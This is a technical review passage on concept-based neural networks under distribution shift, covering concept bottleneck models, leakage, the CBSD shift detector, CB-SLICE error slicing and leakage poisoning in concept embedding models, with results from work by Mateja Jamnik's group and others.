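# Concept-based models under distribution shift: the work of Mateja Jamnik's group

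## Concept-based models, human corrections and changes in the data

Concept-based models are neural networks that first predict concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "striped" or "medium-sized", and then predict a label from those concepts. A person can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong.

Mateja Jamnik is a full professor of artificial intelligence in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at the University of Cambridge. Her homepage describes research that combines AI reasoning with machine learning to make AI systems easier to explain, with applications in personalised medicine and tutoring.

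### Two functions in a row

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an older idea. A CBM consists of two functions. The first, $g$, takes an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, and returns the probability of each concept, such as "black wings", "black beak" or "large". The second, $f$, takes only these probabilities and returns a label, here the species. The full prediction is $f(g(x))$. The list of probabilities is called the bottleneck because all the information $f$ receives about the photograph passes through it.

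Almost any image network can be turned into a CBM. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, then added a training penalty when those neurons differed from human-supplied concept labels. Each training image therefore needs labels for its concepts as well as for the bird's species, but the trained model needs only the image. Their bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and they used 112 yes-or-no concepts for colours, shapes and patterns. Most later work on these models also uses this dataset.

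There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images while $f$ learns to predict species from the true concept labels, so $f$ first receives $g$'s imperfect guesses at test time. Sequential training finishes $g$ first and then trains $f$ on what $g$ actually outputs, errors included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L_Y(f(g(x)),\,y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x),\,c_j),$$

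where $y$ is the true label, $c_j$ the true value of concept $j$, and the two $L$ terms measure the label error and the concept error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. Near zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential kind.

On the birds, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with about 24% for the other two CBMs and 17.5% for an ordinary network with the same architecture. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, the CBMs did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy only on the birds, where joint training recovered most of the loss because it can adjust the concept values from $g$ to help $f$. Adjusting them this way also causes problems later.

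### Correcting a concept

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, which a model may label a crow if it is medium-sized and a raven if it is large. Suppose a photograph shows a raven, and $g$ returns 0.95 for black wings, 0.9 for a black beak, 0.8 for "medium-sized" and 0.2 for "large" (invented numbers). From this list $f$ predicts a crow. A birdwatcher sees that the bird is large and sets "medium-sized" to 0 and "large" to 1, leaving the other values unchanged. When $f$ runs again on the edited list, it predicts a raven.

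This is a concept intervention. It does not retrain the model or change the photograph. It also does not imply that the concept causes the outcome. Swelling in a knee can be good evidence of arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling can still make the predicted grade more accurate. Interventions are attractive because the person correcting the model may know less than the model is supposed to. For example, many people who cannot tell a raven from a crow can tell a large bird from a medium-sized one.

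Koh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated expert who looked up the true concept values in the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade (on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, so one answer settled every wing-colour concept. The gain was large only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the particular bird.

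These gains are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledged, because their simulated expert never makes a mistake. The bird labels also hide variation within species, since the researchers used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concepts. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still tests interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true values, group by group. Much of what this literature reports about human corrections therefore comes from simulated corrections that contain no errors.

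The usual measure of success is intervenability, meaning how much label accuracy rises as an expert corrects more concepts. High accuracy before correction does not guarantee high intervenability. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with a very small $\lambda$, correcting its concepts made the predicted grades slightly worse. Independent models gained the most from full correction because their $f$ had trained on true concept values, which are what an expert supplies. In the other two kinds of model, $f$ had trained on $g$'s predictions, so correcting them can create a small mismatch between training and use, even on familiar photographs.

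### When the data change

Such a mismatch in the data as a whole is a distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from its training data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, call the training distribution the source, $p$, and the distribution in use the target, $q$. Detecting a shift means testing whether $p(x) = q(x)$. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). Rabanser and colleagues stress that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when a shift occurs, though many shifts are harmless.

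Corruption is the easiest shift to picture. For example, a failing camera sensor might cover every photograph in grain. The same birds appear in the same proportions, but the pixels no longer resemble those in the training images. Rabanser and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise of three strengths to 10%, 50% or all of the test images. Human corrections look promising here because a person can often still recognise what is in a grainy image. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who can still read a noisy X-ray and could help the model by supplying some of the concepts.

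The frequency of classes or concepts in a dataset can change even when no image is corrupted. If a bird model trained on equal numbers of all species is moved to a harbour in winter, most of the birds it sees will be gulls. Each photograph will look normal, so the change can only be detected from a batch of them. Rabanser and colleagues simulated such shifts by deleting a share of one class from the test data, which they call a knock-out. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) extended this method from classes to concept values. Deleting images of red objects, for instance, changes the mix of colours even if colour has nothing to do with the label. They call this a concept shift.

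A third kind of shift breaks a coincidence that the model relied on during training. Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to test this. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test images they shuffled the pairing, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead. An ordinary network, which had used the background as a clue, got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the CBMs got between 48% and 50% wrong.

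Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Black wings occur on many species, so they appear against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor guide to wing colour. The jointly trained CBM still made more than twice as many errors as it did on the ordinary bird photographs, and Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts will not necessarily make a model more robust.

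### Missing concepts and leakage

All of this assumes that the concepts are enough to determine the label, which is often false. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced completeness as a measure of how sufficient a set of concepts is for explaining a model's predictions. For a CBM, the annotated concepts are incomplete when they lack information needed to predict the label. If annotators recorded colours but never size, the crow and the raven would have identical lists, and no choice of $f$ could separate them. Formally, the concepts $C$ are incomplete when the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is well above zero, which means that the image $X$ carries information about the label $Y$ that the concepts don't.

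*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are normally incomplete in practice, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

Suppose that the colour-only model does tell crows from ravens. Information about size must then have reached $f$, possibly through the concept values themselves. If $g$ returns 0.95 for "black wings" on ravens and 0.85 on crows, a person reads both as black wings, but $f$ can use the difference. Leakage occurs when information beyond the annotated concepts reaches the label predictor, through the concept representations or around them. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, in which a concept's representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries more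 information about some other concept than the true values would.

Joint training encourages leakage because the label error acts directly on $g$. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), which Jamnik co-wrote, showed this with knee X-ray models that each used a single concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBMs had only their own estimate of the concept, yet their errors were lower, from 0.44 to 0.50, so the estimates must have carried information beyond the concept's value.

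Margeloiu and colleagues found little sign of this in sequential models, whose $g$ never trains on the label. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models leak too. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a CBM to say whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have stayed at 50%, but it reached 69%. The probability that $g$ assigns to "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, which carries information about the image's shape. Missing concepts make leakage worse, because joint training then encodes the missing information in the remaining concepts.

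The design of a plain CBM includes a bottleneck but doesn't guarantee that the trained model will have one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this point and proposes a training term that removes everything unrelated to a concept from that concept's representation.

Other designers let information through on purpose to improve accuracy. In a test by Espinosa Zarlenga on bird data with only 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons beside its concepts reached 73.3%. Few users would give up that much accuracy to reduce leakage. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a side channel from the image straight to the label, but noted the drawback that it may also carry information about the concept an expert is trying to correct. Researchers still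 disagree about whether leakage is harmful overall.

### From concepts to shifts

Jamnik's group came to distribution shift through a series of papers on how networks use concepts. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained without concepts. For each concept, they found the layer that predicted it best, and then fitted a simple model from the extracted concepts to the network's output. This model agreed with the network at least 99% of the time on drawings of simple shapes but only 74% on the birds, and they concluded that the bird network relied on information outside the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues then studied CBMs, using both the single-concept test and maps of which pixels influenced each concept. The maps showed that "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, although they cautioned that such maps may be poorly suited to the job.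 To address missing concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which computes a vector from the input for each concept instead of a single number. CEMs matched or beat ordinary networks on accuracy, even on a task with six concepts for 256 classes of face, and still improved when an expert corrected them. However, those tests used images much like the training images.

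That left two questions about what happens when the images change. Existing detectors could detect that a batch of new images differed from the old ones, but not explain how. Wijaya and colleagues asked whether concepts could show what had changed, for example that the birds are now larger. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues asked about single unfamiliar images. If a photograph is too grainy for the model but not for the birdwatcher, they wanted to know whether the model gets the species right once the birdwatcher supplies the right concepts.

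## Using concepts to detect and explain a shift, from 2021 to 2026

### Black-box shift detection

Suppose a hospital trains a network in August to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the network predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of new patients, but in January the figure rises to 5%. Since the network has not changed, the X-rays must have. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) turned this reasoning into a method called black-box shift detection. It needs no labels for the new X-rays and no access to the network's internals.

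The method replaces each image with the network's prediction $\hat y$ and runs a statistical test on the predictions for old and new data. Testing the images directly would be harder, because such tests lose power when each item consists of thousands of pixels. Lipton and colleagues proved that the shortcut is sound under label shift, where the classes change in frequency but the images within each class look the same as before. In that case

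$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y),$$

where $p(\hat y \mid y)$ is the rate at which the network predicts $\hat y$ for images of class $y$, measured on old data, and $q(y)$ is the unknown new frequency of that class. As long as these rates are different enough to tell the classes apart (formally, the confusion matrix is invertible), the predictions change in frequency exactly when the classes do. The network may even be biased or inaccurate. Solving the equation for $q(y)$ also estimates how common each class has become, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) still proposes the method for that purpose.

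Rabanser and colleagues then tried the idea on shifts that break the label-shift assumption. One version ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the network's probabilities for each of the $K$ classes. This test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. Because each of the $K$ tests could give a false alarm, they reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below $0.05/K$. A simpler version kept only the predicted class and used a chi-squared test to compare how often each class was predicted in the old and new data. The version with probabilities was the best detector overall. With 50 new images, it detected the simulated shifts 47% of the time, compared with 26% for tests on raw pixels. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 72%.

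An alarm of this kind does not show what has changed. When Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they found an unintended shift between the official training and test images. To find the cause, they trained a second network to tell the two sets apart and looked at the images it classified most confidently. They noticed by eye that many were sixes, and that the training sixes leaned slightly to the right.

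### Testing each concept

Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), the method of Wijaya and colleagues, runs similar tests on predicted concepts instead of predicted labels. The concept half of a CBM, trained on the old data, first predicts every concept for a batch of held-out old images and a batch of new ones. A separate test for each concept then compares the two sets of predictions and produces a test statistic $t_i$ and a p-value. If at least one concept differs significantly, CBSD declares a shift. It then ranks the concepts by their concept shift score,

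$$\mathrm{CSS}_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} t_l},$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts.

Suppose a bird model has three concepts, and the tests give invented statistics of 0.30 for size, 0.06 for wing colour and 0.04 for beak colour. Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives scores of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If only size has a significant p-value, CBSD reports a shift and identifies size as the affected concept. The score doesn't show whether the new birds are larger or smaller, so a user would have to check the predicted sizes.

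Wijaya and colleagues tested CBSD on two sets of computer-drawn images. dSprites shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, with varying size, rotation and position, and the label was the shape. 3dshapes shows a coloured object in a coloured room, and the label was one of 32 combinations of size and shape. They applied noise, knock-outs, concept shifts and geometric changes such as translation and zoom, closely following the set-up of Rabanser and colleagues. They varied the number of test images from 10 to 10,000 and ran each configuration 100 times at a 5% significance level. They also included cases with no shift to check for false alarms.

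The methods differed most clearly when the mix of sizes in dSprites changed, which doesn't affect the shape. CBSD detected the change. The black-box version that kept only the predicted class never did, and the version with probabilities did so only in some cases with many test images. When a shift affected the label itself, as a knock-out does, CBSD and the black-box methods performed about equally well. Principal component analysis and random projection, two general-purpose ways of compressing images, detected some changes unrelated to the label but failed on the knock-outs.

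The black-box network classified shapes with 100% accuracy on held-out images, which required it to output "heart" for both large and small hearts. If small hearts replace all the large ones, the network still outputs "heart" equally often, so a test on its outputs cannot detect this shift. A concept predictor has a separate output for size, which changes when the large hearts are replaced.

CBSD's rankings also mostly matched the changes that the researchers had made. Shape scored highest after a knock-out on dSprites, size after a change in the mix of sizes, and the two position concepts after a translation. On 3dshapes, size scored much higher than shape even though the label depended on both. Wijaya and colleagues called this interesting but did not explain it. If the shift was a knock-out, the reason may be that the dataset has eight sizes but only four shapes. Removing one size-and-shape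 combination takes away a quarter of the images of that size but only an eighth of the images of that shape.

### How far the results go

Some of CBSD's advantage came from extra information. Its network had trained on labels for size, position and rotation, while the black-box network had trained on shape alone. The drawing program can supply these labels for computer-drawn images, but somebody has to supply them for photographs. Missing a change in size also may not be a fault, since a shape classifier that works at every size loses no accuracy when the large hearts disappear. Detecting the change is more useful for deciding which images to collect next, one of the uses that Wijaya and colleagues propose.

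A more serious problem is that CBSD tests predictions of concepts, which can change when the concepts themselves do not. When the researchers added noise to dSprites, every concept appeared affected, with size and rotation among the most affected. A user who saw only the ranking would look for a change in size that had never happened. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024), which Jamnik co-wrote, examines the related question of whether concept predictors use the parts of the input relevant to the concept. If a "wing colour" output also responds to the background, a new background can look like a change in wing colour.

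The concept predictors also varied in accuracy. On dSprites they were 100% accurate for shape and size, 87% and 88% for the two position concepts, and only 52% for rotation. Rotation had 40 possible values, so 52% is far above chance, and some errors were unavoidable because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Detection can still work with these errors, because the mathematics of Lipton and colleagues allows for inaccurate predictors. The ranking is more easily distorted, since frequent errors can make a real change in rotation look smaller than an equal change in size.

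The scores have two weaknesses. They always sum to one across the concepts, so they measure only how the concepts compare with each other. If all three statistics in the bird example were ten times smaller, the scores would still be 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the chi-squared version of CBSD calculates the scores from the raw statistics, as the formula implies, they also favour concepts with more categories. When nothing has changed, the expected value of a chi-squared statistic is one less than the number of categories, or about 39 for rotation and 2 for shape. Rotation would therefore get about 36% of the total on unchanged dSprites images, and shape about 2%. The p-values allow for the number of categories, so they are a better guide to whether a concept has changed.

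Another difficulty does not show up in computer-drawn datasets, because they contain every combination of concepts. In photographs, some concepts tend to occur together, and a shift may change only how they combine. For example, half the birds in the old data might be large and black and half small and white, while in the new data half are large and white and half small and black. Each size and colour is as frequent as before, so separate tests on size and colour would not detect the shift. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) addresses the same problem in sensor networks. An attacker who replays yesterday's readings from one sensor reproduces that sensor's usual distribution but breaks its relation to the others. The method therefore tests for a change in the distribution of each sensor's values given the values of all the others.

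### Two meanings of "concept shift"

Wijaya and colleagues use "concept shift" to mean a change in concept frequencies, but most of the literature uses it to mean a change in the relationship between the inputs and the classes. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) define it in this second way in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, and they complain that the terminology in this field is still confusing. For example, if doctors adopted a stricter definition of severe arthritis, that would be a concept shift in the usual sense, because the same knee X-ray would get a different grade.

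CBSD cannot detect this kind of change because it uses no labels for the new data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that no method can observe a change in the relationship without new labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses the usual kind. Its method, SGShift, searches for a small set of features that accounts for a model's loss of performance on new data. SGShift works on tables of data, and the paper leaves images to future work.

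### Earlier and later explanations of shift

CBSD was not the first explainable shift detection method, although Wijaya and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was. Hinder and Hammer had already explained detected changes by example in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020). Their algorithm picks typical items from one period and pairs each with a similar item from another, so that a person can see what differs. They cite a still earlier method that highlighted individual features. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, also lists a 2019 workshop paper called "Labelless concept drift detection and explanation". None of this work contradicts the narrower claim that CBSD was the first detector to explain shifts in images by testing concepts that people had named and labelled.

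Later work mostly tried to do without the concept labels. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, generate sentences that might describe the difference between two sets of images, then select the ones that fit. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, look for a simple rule that would turn the old data into the new, and apply this method to tables, text and images. Still, according to *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024), most research on shifts had not tried to explain them in terms people understand.

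The closest successor to CBSD is a short experiment in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023). A user types a concept such as "indoors", and the method converts it into a vector and measures how similar each image's representation is to that vector. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the similarities in two datasets. The experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken inside people's homes. It correctly identified ObjectNet images as significantly more "indoors". This applies CBSD's procedure to real photographs without concept labels, but the experiment tested only one concept, and the correct result was known beforehand.

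The method in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) needs no list of concepts. The researchers train a classifier to distinguish images from before and after a change, extract recurring visual patterns from both periods, and measure which patterns matter most to the classifier. In one case, white wolves and grey foxes replaced red wolves and Arctic foxes, while timber wolves and red foxes stayed. The patterns found only before the change included the body of a red wolf and the fur of an Arctic fox, while patterns from the timber wolves and red foxes appeared in both periods. The patterns have no names, so a person has to look at a sample patch of each and decide what it shows.

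*DriftScope* (2026) applies the same approach to image generators. It compares the images a generator produces before and after being adapted to a new purpose, using concepts extracted automatically by a separate network. Many concepts besides the intended one changed in frequency. The analysis identifies which concepts changed but, as *DriftScope* acknowledges, not whether the generator lost any ability as a result. CBSD has the same limitation, since a large score does not mean that the model makes more mistakes.

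### Explaining errors instead of changes

Linking concepts to mistakes requires labels to identify which predictions are wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which Jamnik also co-wrote, uses concepts to find error slices, which are groups of inputs on which a model fails for a shared reason. It examines a single labelled dataset, which in the paper's experiments had the same distribution as the training data, so it can find failures even when there is no shift. CBSD compares two datasets and needs no labels for the new one, but the shift it reports may not cause any failures.

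CB-SLICE takes the held-out images that a CBM misclassified and processes them in three steps. It first finds the concepts with the most influence on the wrong answers. For each concept $i$ it sets the prediction $\hat c_i$ to 0 and then to 1, and measures how far the predicted label distribution $\hat y$ moves:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

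Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\hat c_i$ weights the two outcomes by their predicted probabilities. The method averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages, ten per class in the experiments.

In the second step, it clusters the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts. Two extra training terms encourage errors in the same cluster to share true and predicted concept values, so that each cluster contains the same kind of mistake. The third step explains each cluster by changing one concept at a time to find which changes would move images out of it. The concepts that would do so become the cluster's keywords, each marked with whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent and whether that prediction was right.

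Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak spots, such as cats outdoors in a set where most cats are indoors. Their main measure, Precision@10, matches each known group to the slice that fits it best and gives the share of that slice's ten most typical images that belong to the group. Among the rival methods, Domino clusters images using a model trained on pictures and text, while GEORGE clusters the network's internal representations within each class. The scores for CBMs with sequential training were:

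| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land and water birds on mixed backgrounds) | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

GEORGE and CB-SLICE are practically tied on MetaShift, though CB-SLICE did better there on a second measure, the share of the whole slice that belongs to the known group (0.76 against 0.69). Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds is also small, given a standard deviation of 0.07 across five runs. The other two leads are large, but the tests suited the method because the concept lists included the attributes that defined the known weak spots, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. People looking for an unknown weakness cannot be sure that their list includes the attribute that defines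 it.

The most informative result is a slice of land birds that the model mistook for water birds. CB-SLICE's keywords linked these errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size". In this dataset, about 94% of medium-sized birds are water birds, and the figure is close to 100% for medium-sized birds on a lake, so a model that misjudged the size of a land bird on a lake was likely to call it a water bird. The water background alone does not explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, even though most water birds in the training images appear on water. Based on the keywords, improving the size predictions could also help, in addition to collecting more photographs of land birds on water.

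Some slices had no concept errors. In MNIST-Sum, 90% of the images showing two ones were red, and the model failed on the rest although it recognised both digits. The label predictor had been trained on too few non-red examples of two ones. This contradicts the paper's opening argument that systematic errors in a CBM must start with wrong concept predictions, but it makes the method more useful, because errors in concept prediction and label prediction need different repairs.

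Konforti and colleagues warn that CB-SLICE may work less well when the concept labels are noisy or the concept list is incomplete. It also explains only CBMs. A team that uses an ordinary network could train a CBM to study the data, but the two models may fail differently. On water birds photographed against land, the ordinary network was right 75.0% of the time and the sequential CBM 47.7%. To limit leakage, the researchers gave the label predictor only yes-or-no concept values. Models such as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' MixCEM pass on more than this, so some of their errors could come from information that no concept on the list describes.

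## Why human corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the MixCEM design of 2025

### What a correction changes in a concept embedding model

Correcting the concept "large" in a plain CBM replaces one number with another. In a CEM, which uses a vector for each concept, the same correction replaces much less of what the label predictor receives.

In the 2022 design by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, an image network first turns the photograph into a list of features. For each concept $i$, two small layers then compute two vectors from those features: an active vector $\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{+}$, for use when the concept is present, and an inactive vector $\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{-}$, for use when it is absent. A scoring function takes both vectors and returns the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The model uses this probability to mix the two:

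$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = \hat p_i\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{-}.$$

The mixed vectors, joined end to end, form the bottleneck, and a linear layer predicts the label from it. With 112 bird concepts and vectors of 16 numbers each, the bottleneck holds 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

If the model gives "large" a probability of 0.1, the mixed vector is one tenth the active vector and nine tenths the inactive one. When an expert sees that the bird is large and sets the probability to 1, the mixed vector becomes the active vector. To prepare the label predictor for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replaced some predicted probabilities with the true values during training. For each replaced probability, the label error adjusted only the vector that matched the truth, which helped give the two vectors different meanings.

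The network computes the active vector for "large" from the photograph, so two large birds have two different active vectors. This is deliberate, because it lets the vector also carry useful details that nobody annotated, such as the colour of the bill. But when grain covers the photograph, it changes the features and therefore both vectors of every concept. The expert's correction selects the right vector of the two, but the network computed that vector from corrupted features, and the label predictor has never trained on anything like it.

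In a plain CBM, a correction sets a concept's value to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, whatever the photograph looks like. Once the expert has corrected every concept, the bottleneck contains only these values, so a clear photograph and a grainy one with the same concepts get the same prediction.

### Evidence of leakage poisoning

In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the difference on bird photographs. They made the concept set incomplete by randomly keeping only 7 of its 28 groups, which left 22 concepts about features such as bill shape, head pattern and breast colour. To make OOD images, they changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test photograph to their minimum or maximum, which scatters dots over the picture. A simulated expert then supplied the true concept values. The table gives the percentage of birds each model named correctly.

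| Model | Clear, no corrections | Clear, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM (joint training) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 5.4 | 79.6 |
| CEM | 74.4 | 92.1 | 6.8 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid CBM (50 extra unlabelled neurons) | 72.1 | 87.5 | 4.8 | 24.3 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 60.6 | 87.8 | 4.3 | 87.8 |

Before any correction, noise severely reduces the accuracy of all four models. Corrections restore the plain CBM to its accuracy on clear photographs, while the CEM recovers less than half of its own. Both models received the same true concept values, so the CEM's shortfall must come from the other information in its vectors.

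On clear photographs the same information is useful. Some species share all 22 concept values, so a classifier that saw only those values could not tell those species apart, and it reached about 87.6% accuracy. The CEM reached 92.1% after the expert had corrected every concept, so its vectors still carried helpful details. Espinosa Zarlenga has since argued that some leakage is benign.

A correction in the hybrid CBM does not change the 50 extra neurons, and this model did worst on noisy photographs. The probabilistic CBM represents concepts by vectors, as the CEM does, but a correction replaces the vector with a learned average that is the same for every photograph, and this model recovered fully. The failure therefore comes from vectors that still depend on the photograph after a correction, not from using vectors as such.

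Annotating more concepts does not reliably prevent the problem. With all 112 bird concepts available and corrected, the CEM's accuracy fell only from 98.8% on clear photographs to 96.1% on noisy ones. But on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, it fell from 98.9% to 44.8%, while the plain CBM scored 99.5% on both clear and noisy photographs. A complete list of concepts makes leakage unnecessary, but nothing in a CEM's training stops the label predictor from relying on it.

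Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the bottlenecks with t-SNE, a method that draws a flat map in which similar vectors lie close together. The CEM's bottlenecks for clear and noisy bird images formed separate clusters and stayed separate after the expert had corrected every concept. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the map illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but it is consistent with the accuracy figures. They named the effect leakage poisoning. The leaked information itself becomes OOD and remains in the bottleneck after the corrections.

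They also observed that the CEM's concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy photographs than on clear ones, and they based their remedy on this. A model's uncertainty could therefore signal that a photograph is unfamiliar, and some OOD detectors already use it that way.

### Two requirements in conflict

From these results, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two requirements for concept-based models, in addition to accurate labels, accurate concepts and intervenability.

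They call one of them completeness-agnosticism. A model should predict labels about equally well whichever concepts people happened to annotate. Let $\mathcal P_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be any training distribution, and let $\mathcal P_*$ be one whose concepts $C_*$ are complete, meaning that they carry at least as much information about the label as the image does: $I(X;Y) \le I(C_*;Y)$. The requirement is then

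$$f^{(\mathcal P_*)}\big(g^{(\mathcal P_*)}(x)\big) \approx f^{(\mathcal P_{\mathrm{tr}})}\big(g^{(\mathcal P_{\mathrm{tr}})}(x)\big),$$

where the superscripts show which distribution each model trained on. The plain CBM fails this test. Its accuracy on clear bird photographs fell from 71.0% to 56.5% when the researchers cut the concepts from 112 to 22. The CEM's fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%.

Bounded intervenability sets a minimum for what corrections should achieve. After an expert has supplied the true values $\mathbf c_S$ of some set of concepts $S$, the model should do at least as well as an ideal classifier that knows those values and nothing else:

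$$\mathbb E_{(x,c,y)\sim \mathcal P_{\mathrm{te}}}\big[\mathcal I(x,S,\mathbf c_S)_y\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{(x,c,y)\sim \mathcal P_{\mathrm{d}}}\big[P(y \mid \mathbf c_S)\big].$$

On the left, $\mathcal I(x,S,\mathbf c_S)_y$ is the probability that the corrected model gives to the true label, averaged over any test distribution $\mathcal P_{\mathrm{te}}$. The right side is the same average for the ideal classifier on the real data distribution $\mathcal P_{\mathrm{d}}$. In the grainy-photograph case, the model should do at least as well with the photograph and the birdwatcher's answers as it would with the answers alone.

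Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet on every test distribution, because a test set might contain only species that the concepts cannot distinguish from a more common one. It is still reasonable for noisy copies of ordinary test photographs. To estimate it, the researchers trained a small network to predict species from true concept values alone, hiding some of the values at random during training so that one network could handle any subset.

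With no corrections, the minimum is about 0.5%, the result of guessing among 200 species, so a model can misclassify almost every noisy photograph and still meet it. The minimum rises quickly as the expert corrects more. On noisy photographs with the 22-concept list, the CEM was above the minimum when the expert had corrected 20% of the concept groups (12.9% against 7.8%), slightly below it at 40% (17.5% against 18.7%) and far below it at 60% (29.7% against 55.5%). The plain CBM was also below the minimum by the end (79.6% against 87.6%). Its corrected predictions are the same for clear and noisy photographs, but they are less accurate than the concepts allow.

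The two requirements conflict. To be accurate with an incomplete list of concepts, a model needs information from the image that the concepts lack, and it must keep that information when an expert makes corrections. On clear animal photographs with only nine concepts, correcting all nine reduced the plain CBM's accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%, probably because the constants overwrote useful leaked information. But bounded intervenability requires corrections to return the bottleneck to values the label predictor was trained on, even when the image is unfamiliar, and any image information that remains after the corrections makes this harder.

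Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, based on their experiments rather than a proof. The trade-off is unavoidable only for a model that treats all images alike. A model that let image information through for familiar photographs and blocked it for unfamiliar ones could, in principle, meet both requirements.

### A fixed vector and a gated addition

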